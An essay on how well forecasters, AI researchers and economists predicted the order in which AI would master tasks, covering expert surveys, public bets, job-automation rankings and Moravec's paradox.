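If the ratings for films, novels and proofs are right, Marcus has already lost his 2022 challenge, three years early. The bet with Brundage is closer. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, including those still unclear. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus saw the same difference, giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet but AI a 96% chance of achieving at least three of his earlier milestones before 2030 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

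The 2022 list also allows an unusually clear test of the ordering assumption, because it includes both formalising proofs and cooking a decent meal in a strange kitchen. Formalising a proof means spelling out every step so that a computer can check it, which can take expert mathematicians months, whereas millions of people cook in strange kitchens on holiday. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, with some help from experts. By December 2026 an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. According to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), the main result has a computer-checked proof.

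That doesn't quite settle the formalisation task, because the bet's clarified terms require success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and nobody appears to have run that test. But the remaining doubt is whether AI can formalise papers consistently, whereas no robot has come close to working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks such as cooking out of their bet, partly because they did not want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They agreed that success on eight of the ten remaining tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, even if robots still could not cook. Marcus never claimed that robots would have to cook before machines could formalise proofs, so he is not scored a second time on this point.

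## Did AI researchers predict the right order?

Claims about coffee, left turns and trophies are still quoted because they are memorable, so they don't show how often such claims fail. Surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked hundreds, and later thousands, of researchers to predict when AI will be able to do each task on the same list, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and has kept all the answers.

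In 2016 the researchers predicted fairly well how many of the tasks machines would master over the next few years, but they were much worse at predicting which ones.

### Thirty-two tasks

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent predicted when AI would be able to do four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, so only a few dozen people judged any one task. The list included phone banking, writing a hit song, transcribing speech in a noisy room and beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds.

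AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that the survey asked respondents when each task would be "feasible", not when a machine would actually do it. A task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to, so a task could be feasible for years without anyone doing it.

The organisers asked the question in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should have agreed but often didn't. For a song good enough to reach the American Top 40, the median respondent who gave years expected a 50% chance within ten years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities expected 27.5%.

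Even the order of the tasks could depend on how the question was asked. Respondents who estimated years put laundry well ahead of building any LEGO set (5.5 years against 10), but those who estimated probabilities thought LEGO slightly more likely within a decade. On the broadest questions, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in about 45 years, but to be able to take over every job only in about 122 years, even though a machine that could do every task could do every job.

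The survey is an imperfect test of the ordering assumption, because the respondents knew a lot about AI and did not simply rank the tasks by how easy people find them. They expected the first feasible task to be winning the World Series of Poker, which few people could do. But they put laundry near the start of the list and research mathematics at the very end, as most people would.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers widened the 2023 survey to authors from six conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50. About 15% of those they reached took part, 2,778 in all, giving around 250 estimates per task. The organisers kept the original 32 tasks, with small wording changes, and added seven.

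In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the forecast date had moved later for 15 of them, despite years of rapid progress.

### How good were the 2016 forecasts?

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, found that machines had publicly done ten of the 32 tasks by early 2023. The 2016 forecasts implied about nine, so the AI researchers had judged the overall pace well.

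He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

*B* = (1/32) × Σ(*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *f* is the forecast probability for a task, and *o* is 1 if a machine had done it and 0 if not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The survey was about six and a half years old by then. Levermore allowed one year for building the system, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead.

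For simplicity, he rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. After rounding, the researchers had given a 50% chance that machines could do laundry by then. No machine had managed it, so laundry added (0.5 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.25 to the total. They had given simple Python programs 10%, and machines could already write them, so that forecast added (0.1 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81.

The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task correspondingly sooner. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which kinds of AI would advance fastest.

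That comparison flatters them, because he shuffled the forecasts only once. The average over all possible shuffles can be worked out from his table. The average squared forecast is 0.0875, the average forecast is 0.2125, and the share of tasks done is 10/32, or 0.3125. The average shuffled score is therefore

0.0875 − (2 × 0.2125 × 0.3125) + 0.3125 ≈ 0.27

So the real forecasts beat a typical shuffle by about 0.05, half as much as his single shuffle suggested. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of individual tasks hardly improved on that score, although Levermore's rounding made their result look worse and their true score was probably a little better.

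AI researchers predicted the order partly right. Their average forecast was about 30% for the tasks that machines had done by 2023 and about 17% for the others. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. For example, they expected machines to take about five years to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft and about ten to give good answers to open-ended factual questions, but machines managed the questions first.

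### Why did the 2022 forecasts do so much worse?

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had retested Marcus's prompts, graded the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He found that the researchers' predicted dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. He wrote that he would have been in awe of them if he had not then looked at the 2022 survey.

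By his count, machines had done nine of the tasks by early 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

The organisers wanted to keep the list of tasks the same, so it included some that AI had already done when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected a machine to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That would not explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

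Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to master the tasks with the actual order. The correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The respondents expected machines to master Angry Birds first, but machines still had not mastered it.

He suspected that many researchers had no real forecast in mind and chose a number that sounded right. Saying "six years" is a way to say that a problem is hard but good people are working on it, and it sounds equally reasonable in any year. In 2016 the median respondent predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in seven years, and was right. A respondent who gave a similar answer in 2022 was badly wrong, because ChatGPT was only months away.

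The surveys give some support to this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved three years later. No forecast would have moved if researchers had stuck to the same dates, and every forecast would have moved six years later if they had always named the same number of years.

Levermore's and Alexander's results conflict less than they first appear to, partly because Levermore scored the 2016 survey, while Alexander's low correlation comes from the 2022 one. They also used different measures. Forecasters can improve their Brier score by getting the total number of successes right, even if they get the order wrong, whereas a correlation measures only the order. Levermore's table gives a correlation of only 0.29 between the rounded forecasts and the outcomes. With 32 tasks, even worthless forecasts would often produce correlations of 0.18 in either direction, so neither result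 shows much skill at predicting the order.

### Where the graders disagree

Alexander counted the school essay as done in 2023, but Levermore, who finished at the end of February that year, did not. The essay had to earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, so both verdicts are defensible. Changing Levermore's verdict would raise his score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Alexander also graded two tasks inconsistently. He counted transcribing speech and filming a scene from a new angle as done when he graded the 2016 forecasts, but as not done when he graded the 2022 forecasts.

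Both graders may have been too strict about Atari games. In March 2020 Google's DeepMind reported that its Agent57 program had beaten the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard test set. The survey task required better scores than professional game testers on "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. A grader who accepts the standard set would mark the task as done years before the researchers expected it, which would weaken Levermore's finding that progress on games was slow.

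Angry Birds raises a different problem, because nobody can check whether the researchers were right about it. The game has little commercial value, and the annual contest for programs that play it has mostly attracted small university teams. One of the richest laboratories might have been able to win with a year's work, which would make the task feasible in the survey's sense and the researchers' prediction correct.

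### Five tasks, compared in pairs

Five tasks from the 2016 list show how much the judgment of whether researchers predicted the right order depends on what "feasible" means. The forecasts in the table are medians from the respondents who gave years, counted from mid-2016.

| Task | Years until an even chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee | 5.5 | Not shown: robots are still much slower |
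| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | 10 | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km city race, on two legs | 10 | Done in April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 35 | Done in late 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing what to prove | 50 | Proofs since autumn 2026; choosing the theorems is less clear |

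AI reached top scores on the Putnam first. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. Those problems had been public for a year, so the model might have seen solutions. But a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest, eight of them within the exam's time limit. The 2016 respondents who gave probabilities had put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5%.

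The race came next, almost exactly when the researchers expected. On April 19, 2026, a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the men's road record of 12:49. It did not race the fastest people directly, but they would very likely have lost.

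In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's result on four-dimensional spaces followed in early December. Such proofs would merit publication in any top journal. But people had posed both problems long before, and the task as worded also requires a system to come up with its own theorems.

Robots have made less progress on the other two tasks. In Epoch AI's review, robots were still several times slower than people at folding clothes, and nobody appears to have shown a robot that can build any LEGO set it is given.

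Five tasks make ten pairs. The researchers put LEGO and the race level at ten years, which leaves nine pairs with a predicted order.

| What counts as doing a task | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs in the right order | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public demonstration of the whole task, as worded | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but people may choose the theorems | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A top laboratory could have done it within a year, assuming that laundry and LEGO met this standard years ago | 0 | 5 | 4 |

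If only a full public demonstration counts, machines managed the Putnam before laundry, LEGO and the race, and the race before laundry, whereas the researchers had predicted the reverse. The researchers correctly put the race and the Putnam before the theorems. The order of laundry, LEGO and the theorems is undecided because machines have done none of the three. If people may choose which theorems the machines prove, the researchers were also wrong to put laundry and LEGO before the theorems, because machines can prove top-level theorems but still cannot fold laundry at a shop assistant's speed or build any given LEGO set.

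The last row of the table is based on the survey's own definition and the assumption most favorable to the researchers, which is that a rich laboratory could have built a fast laundry folder and a LEGO builder long ago but never tried hard enough. The dates of the other three tasks are then too close together to rank, since each task could have been feasible a year or more before anyone did it.

That assumption is hard to believe about laundry, because Physical Intelligence and other well-funded companies have worked on folding for years and have good reason to make it fast. It is more plausible for LEGO, where the reward for success is small. The fairest count for these five tasks is therefore between four and six wrong pairs out of nine.

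The count should not be applied to the whole list. These tasks are a striking example partly because we already know how they turned out, and the pairs are not independent, since laundry appears in four of the nine. The race also shows that only part of robotics lagged behind the forecasts, because legged movement kept to the timetable and the delays were in tasks that need hands.

By 2022, according to Alexander's tables, the researchers expected machines to match the best Putnam entrants in 2027 instead of 2051, and to prove top-level theorems in 2037 instead of 2066. They had also moved their forecast for laundry from 2021 to 2027. Putting the Putnam in the same year as laundry and LEGO corrected much of their error about the order, but they still expected both of those tasks to come ten years before the theorems.

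In 2023 the organisers added new tasks, including installing the electrical wiring in a new house and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that respondents expected machines to be able to do the wiring in 17 years and the mathematics in 27. Three years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. That proof may not meet the task's definition exactly, because the machine must work without further human input, but no robot has come close to wiring a house alone.

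### A bet on exams, mathematics and dishes

Two AI forecasters included an everyday task in a bet about how soon AI would become dangerous. In April 2022 a widely read post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three-to-one odds in their favour.

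The dishwashing condition was the most demanding. A robot had to load and unload an ordinary dishwasher and put the dishes away in a cupboard, all in less than 120% of the time a person would need. It also had to avoid potentially dish-breaking mistakes in more than 99% of full tests.

| Event | Had it happened by January 1, 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams | Probably not |
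| A training run using more than 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or $1 billion of rented computing | Probably not |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Yes, in May 2024 |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Unclear |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | No |
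| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No public evidence of it |

Both clear successes were in mathematics. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% on MATH, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad standard. Models also averaged well over 80% on MMLU, but the bet required 80% in every subject. Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that more than half of the virology questions they checked contained errors, so 80% in that subject is very hard to reach even with correct answers.

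Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu would have lost the even-odds bet in July 2025, when the second event happened, but both had conceded in 2023. Barnett conceded on March 16, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU. He did not think he had lost yet, but he expected to lose and thought any win would be on a technicality. He also didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23.

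Barnett's explanation of his mistakes is more useful than the result. He had trusted other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems. After Google's Minerva model got about half of them right in June 2022, he downloaded the problems and estimated that about 80% needed only a standard method and little insight. He had also missed that the tests in APPS could pass incorrect programs, and that guessing alone earned 25% on MMLU. The Tesla condition now looked weaker to him too, since most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still thought he and Besiroglu had been right about only one item, the dishwashing robot.

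During the argument over the bet, one of the pair also wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if someone thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars, no dishwashing robots and no AI that did well on mathematical word problems. A reader replied that an AGI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

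In a more specific reply, the person whose post had prompted the bet argued that driving and handling objects require excellent models of the visual world and solving control problems that have little to do with symbolic reasoning. He thought the exams and the programming test were the most likely of the seven events, and that the mathematics was also plausible. He had a better sense of the order than his opponents. He later withdrew his original post because he thought it was unconstructive.

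The inference can't be fully judged until people agree that artificial general intelligence exists, but one part of it has already failed. The pair had grouped mathematics with dishwashing as a sign that such AI was near, but AI became capable at mathematics before dishwashing.

The bet was weaker evidence of its makers' views than many readers thought. For the 2030 version, they staked $500 against $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Barnett said soon after the bet that he expected to lose that version. He saw a large gap between good benchmark scores and an AI that transforms the economy.

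### A forecast that leaves physical work out

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a newer panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In the first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and this happened 14 years before that deadline.

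Panel members often forecast what the panel will later conclude, and these forecasts are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported forecasts of how many members would choose a given scenario as if they were probabilities of that scenario. The organisers corrected this after a critic pointed it out.

In April and May 2026 the panel answered a question about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that:

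- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job; and
- costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Under this definition, unlike LeCun's human-level AI, a system does not have to be able to load a dishwasher, so forecasters can disagree about robots and still agree about AI in general. The panel has covered robotics in a separate survey.

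The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts' date is no earlier than a forecast that includes physical work. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task, physical or not, better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The two groups are made up of different people, and the questions differ in other ways. AI Impacts asked what would be feasible, while the newer panel forecast a system that is on sale and convinces most of the panel. Even so, if the experts expected physical work to come last, leaving out everything that is hard for robots should have brought the date forward a good deal.

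The panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

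## Did economists pick the right jobs as safe?

AI Impacts asked researchers about single tasks, while economists have ranked whole occupations by how easily machines could take them over. Governments have used such rankings to decide which workers need help. A ranking based on mistaken beliefs about which tasks are hard for machines can steer people into the wrong careers.

Much of this work starts from a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They classified tasks as manual or cognitive, and as routine or non-routine. A routine task, such as adding up a column of figures, follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down. People don't understand a non-routine task well enough to put it into code. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks, make professionals more productive at non-routine cognitive tasks, and have little effect on non-routine manual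 work, such as cleaning. These predictions fit the following years well, as office and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale shrank while jobs for managers and cleaners grew.

*The Future of Employment* quotes two everyday tasks that the economists gave as examples of non-routine work: driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. They called these "minor undertakings for most adults". The cheque was already a doubtful example, since by 1998 a commercial system built on LeCun's neural networks was reading several million cheques a day. The economists gave no dates, so their examples can't be scored as forecasts.

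In 2014 Autor named the obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had written that "we can know more than we can tell". People cannot spell out the rules for much of what they do, so programmers cannot put those rules into code. Levy and Murnane had seen the same problem in the left turn across traffic.

With machine learning, automating a task no longer requires someone to spell out the rules, as image recognition and driverless cars show. We are no better at explaining our own skills than before, but that no longer protects a job if there are enough examples to learn from and a way to tell good results from bad ones.

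### Pinker's gardeners, receptionists and cooks

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a bolder forecast in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He argued that a four-year-old who recognises a face, lifts a pencil or answers a question is solving some of the hardest problems in engineering. He therefore expected intelligent machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, and said that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come".

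If "decades" means at least 20 years, Pinker was right about all three safe jobs. Gardeners and cooks still look secure after 32 years, because no robot can look after an ordinary garden or cook in whatever kitchen it is put in. Roughly a million Americans still worked as receptionists in the early 2020s, but that job no longer looks safe. Phone menus and online booking took over part of the work long ago. Pinker had grouped answering a question with lifting a pencil, but answering a question doesn't require hands, and language models can now handle much of a receptionist's conversation.

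Pinker gave no date for the endangered jobs, so that half of the forecast can't be scored. All three jobs still exist. Software does much of what a stock analyst did in 1994, and many parole boards consult a computer's estimate of risk, but people still make the decisions. Like Erdil thirty years later, Pinker expected expert work to be automated first. He did not suggest that other kinds of AI would have to wait until robots could garden.

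### How 70 labels became a ranking of 702 jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published a ranking that contradicted Pinker's. They accepted that machine learning had overcome the need for explicit rules. With enough data, they argued, machines could do almost any task that avoided three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled with cluttered rooms and irregular objects, and with noticing and correcting mistakes such as dropping something.
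- **Creative intelligence.** A program could easily produce something new, but people could not state what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to program it.
- **Social intelligence.** Negotiating, persuading and caring depend on reading emotions and on common sense. The chat programs of the time could not pass for human even in text.

They then built the ranking in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if machines could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
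2. They took nine ratings for every occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. The ratings covered the three bottlenecks, with measures such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled jobs. It learned a score *f* from the nine ratings and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*f*</sup>). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.
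4. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast how many jobs would disappear. It was easy to mistake their estimates for such a forecast. In 2016 President Obama's economic advisers combined the probabilities with wages and calculated that automation threatened 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying over $40.

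To check the method, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained the classifier on half of the 70 jobs and tested it on the rest. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, because nobody could yet observe which jobs machines would be able to do.

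| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | What machines could do by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | 0.3% | Little of the work, most of which is in person |
| Application software developers | 4.2% | Write very large programs, though not without bugs |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Prove famous conjectures |
| Electricians | 15% | No robot is close to wiring a house alone |
| Taxi drivers | 89% | Carry paying passengers in some cities |
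| Groundskeepers | 95% | Mow lawns, but not tend a whole garden |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Make a few set dishes in adapted kitchens |
| Receptionists | 96% | Answer calls and book appointments |
| Telemarketers | 99% | Hold a whole sales call |

The ranking did well on routine office work and telephone sales, and its prediction for taxi drivers looks better now than it did in 2020. But it put the three jobs Pinker called safe among those most at risk, and for two of them Pinker's prediction has been more accurate. It also rated restaurant cooks about twenty times as likely to be automatable as mathematicians, although AI reached the top level in mathematics first.

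Frey and Osborne knew that robots were clumsy, yet their ranking put gardeners and cooks at high risk. This is partly because the O\*NET ratings they used measure dexterity by human standards: screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium one, and open-heart surgery is a high one. Work that most people can do with their hands is therefore rated as undemanding, however hard it is for a robot, and this brought the ordering assumption into the ranking. In the results, the high-risk jobs needed more manual dexterity on average than the low-risk ones (36 against 22), so the low-risk jobs were rated safe mainly because they required creativity and social skill.

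The classifier even contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. Frey and Osborne had marked waiters as safe, but the classifier gave the job a 94% probability of being automated. They had hoped the ratings would correct mistakes in their labels, but so far their label for waiters has been right.

### Which bottlenecks held?

Frey and Osborne's forecast about manipulation has held up best. They thought engineers were unlikely to fully solve the problem within a decade or two, and thirteen years later robots still fail at most household chores. Perception has become much less of an obstacle, as progress in image recognition shows.

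Creativity has not proved to be a technical barrier, at least in mathematics. Frey and Osborne considered mathematicians safe because their work includes developing new principles, and they doubted that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. Mathematicians still have jobs, so the forecast about occupations could still prove right, but it rested on a weak assumption that someone would have to put our creative values into words before a machine could follow them. This is Polanyi's paradox, which Frey and Osborne had rejected as a barrier for other tasks. Language models overcame it in the same way, by learning from examples and from people's ratings of their answers.

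Machines show far more social intelligence in text than in person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a character. No machine does nearly as well in a room with a patient or a client.

A decade after their ranking, Frey and Osborne reached a similar view of social tasks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought AI could do almost any task a person could do remotely. They expected travel agents to disappear, though in 2013 they had given that job only a 10% probability of being automated. They also conceded that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas. But they expected people to keep work that depends on trust built face to face, on conceptual leaps,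 or on acting in messy places where mistakes have serious consequences.

The economists expected too little further progress. They suspected that the models of 2023 might already be close to the limit of what such systems could do, and thought only major breakthroughs would remove the remaining bottlenecks. Models that reason at length before answering arrived the following year, and the proofs of late 2026 are hard to describe as recombination.

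Frey and Osborne also objected to judging a job by adding up the tasks that machines can do. Lamplighters lost their jobs because cities installed electric lights controlled from substations, although no robot ever learned to carry a ladder through the streets and light gas lamps. A job can therefore disappear while every task in it remains hard for a machine, so even a perfect ranking of tasks would not show which jobs are safe.

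### Rankings made for language models

After ChatGPT, economists needed to rank jobs by their exposure to AI that could write but not do physical work. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania produced the best-known ranking in 2023. People and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In the main version, as *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) explains, a task scores 1 if a model alone is enough, 0.5 if the model needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, would score (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.6.

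Eloundou's group estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed in this sense, and that 19% had at least half. Writers, analysts and software developers were among the most exposed. Exposed workers won't necessarily be replaced, because someone who works twice as fast may become more valuable to an employer.

These scores depend on what models can do at the time. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to make a ranking that would last longer, using Erdil's theory of why some human skills are hard to copy. Schaal had three AI models score more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate, on four questions:

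- Do trained workers differ widely in how well they do the task? (On Erdil's theory, wide differences suggest that evolution has not perfected the skill.)
- Are there many digital examples to learn from?
- Can a beginner do it without tacit knowledge, the kind that comes from experience and is hard to put into words?
- Does the human brain lack a special advantage at it, such as its skill at combining touch with sight?

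He averaged the four scores and counted a job's core tasks double. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, the reverse of what Obama's advisers had calculated from the 2013 ranking.

Schaal reports that his scores are negatively related to three rankings from before language models, including Frey and Osborne's. They are positively related to a 2019 ranking by Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with the text of AI patents and concluded that AI would mainly affect highly skilled work. So at least one economist had the broad direction right three years before ChatGPT.

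The low scores for manual jobs are weaker evidence than they look, because Schaal instructed the models to give 0 on the last question to tasks that need a lot of physical handling, with home plumbing repairs as the example. He also gave software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the results. His ranking shows what Erdil's theory implies for each job, but does not test whether the theory is true.

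### What does agreement between AI raters prove?

Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou's group, although his instructions were completely different, and the scores from two of his three models correlate even more closely with each other (0.81). He takes this agreement as support for the method, but it is good evidence only if the raters could have made different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will take, so their scores may reflect the same published opinions.

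Physical work can also make two rankings look more alike than they are. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had AI models judge how easily an AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a score for each attempt. They gave every task that needs a body a score of zero. Across all tasks, their ranking of jobs correlated at 0.91 with that of Eloundou's group. Without the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the scores from human raters fell to about −0.1. Both rankings rated physical tasks such as washing dishes as hard for AI, but they differed on much of the desk work, where the advice matters most to office workers.

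The scores can also differ from model to model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and the rubric from Eloundou's group. Agreement between models was as low as 57%, and one model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's. By contrast, the three models that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used produced nearly identical rankings of jobs, with correlations of about 0.97. Both results can hold because models can rank jobs in much the same order while giving them different scores. The studies also used different rubrics and models.

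Evidence that doesn't come from the raters is more convincing. Schaal cites a study of Microsoft Copilot conversations in which the jobs whose tasks people brought to the chatbot tended to be those with high 2023 exposure scores (the correlation was above 0.7). Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) build usage data into their exposure measure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that researchers should not rely on a model's opinions alone. But chatbot usage data cannot show how soon robots will do manual work.

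### Early evidence from the job market

In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. They measured exposure with the scores from Eloundou's group, so the result is some evidence for that ranking. It counts against Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking, which rated software development among the safer jobs, because young software developers were among the workers whose relative employment fell. More experienced workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall, a difference that a single score for each occupation can't capture.

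Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, rates of finding and switching jobs in the United States have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it than for other workers.

Such results can depend on which AI model rated the jobs. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment across American counties. They found a statistically significant fall when they used one model's scores, but when they used another's they found a small rise that could have been due to chance.

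## Why do people and machines find different things hard?

Frey and Osborne measured dexterity by what people find demanding, and they ranked cooks as easier to replace than mathematicians. Moravec had explained in *Mind Children* why such a measure misleads. He argued that the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving reflect a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". People see and move so well that they do not notice the work involved, and reasoning seems hard only because they are bad at it.

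*Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) explains that our ancestors had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, none of which required arithmetic. A person doing a sum therefore uses a large part of the brain for minutes, though a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do it in milliseconds.

### A landscape under water

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared human skills to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. The higher the ground, the better people are at the skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when computers replaced human calculators. By the 1990s it had reached the foothills, and a program had just solved an algebra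 problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048.

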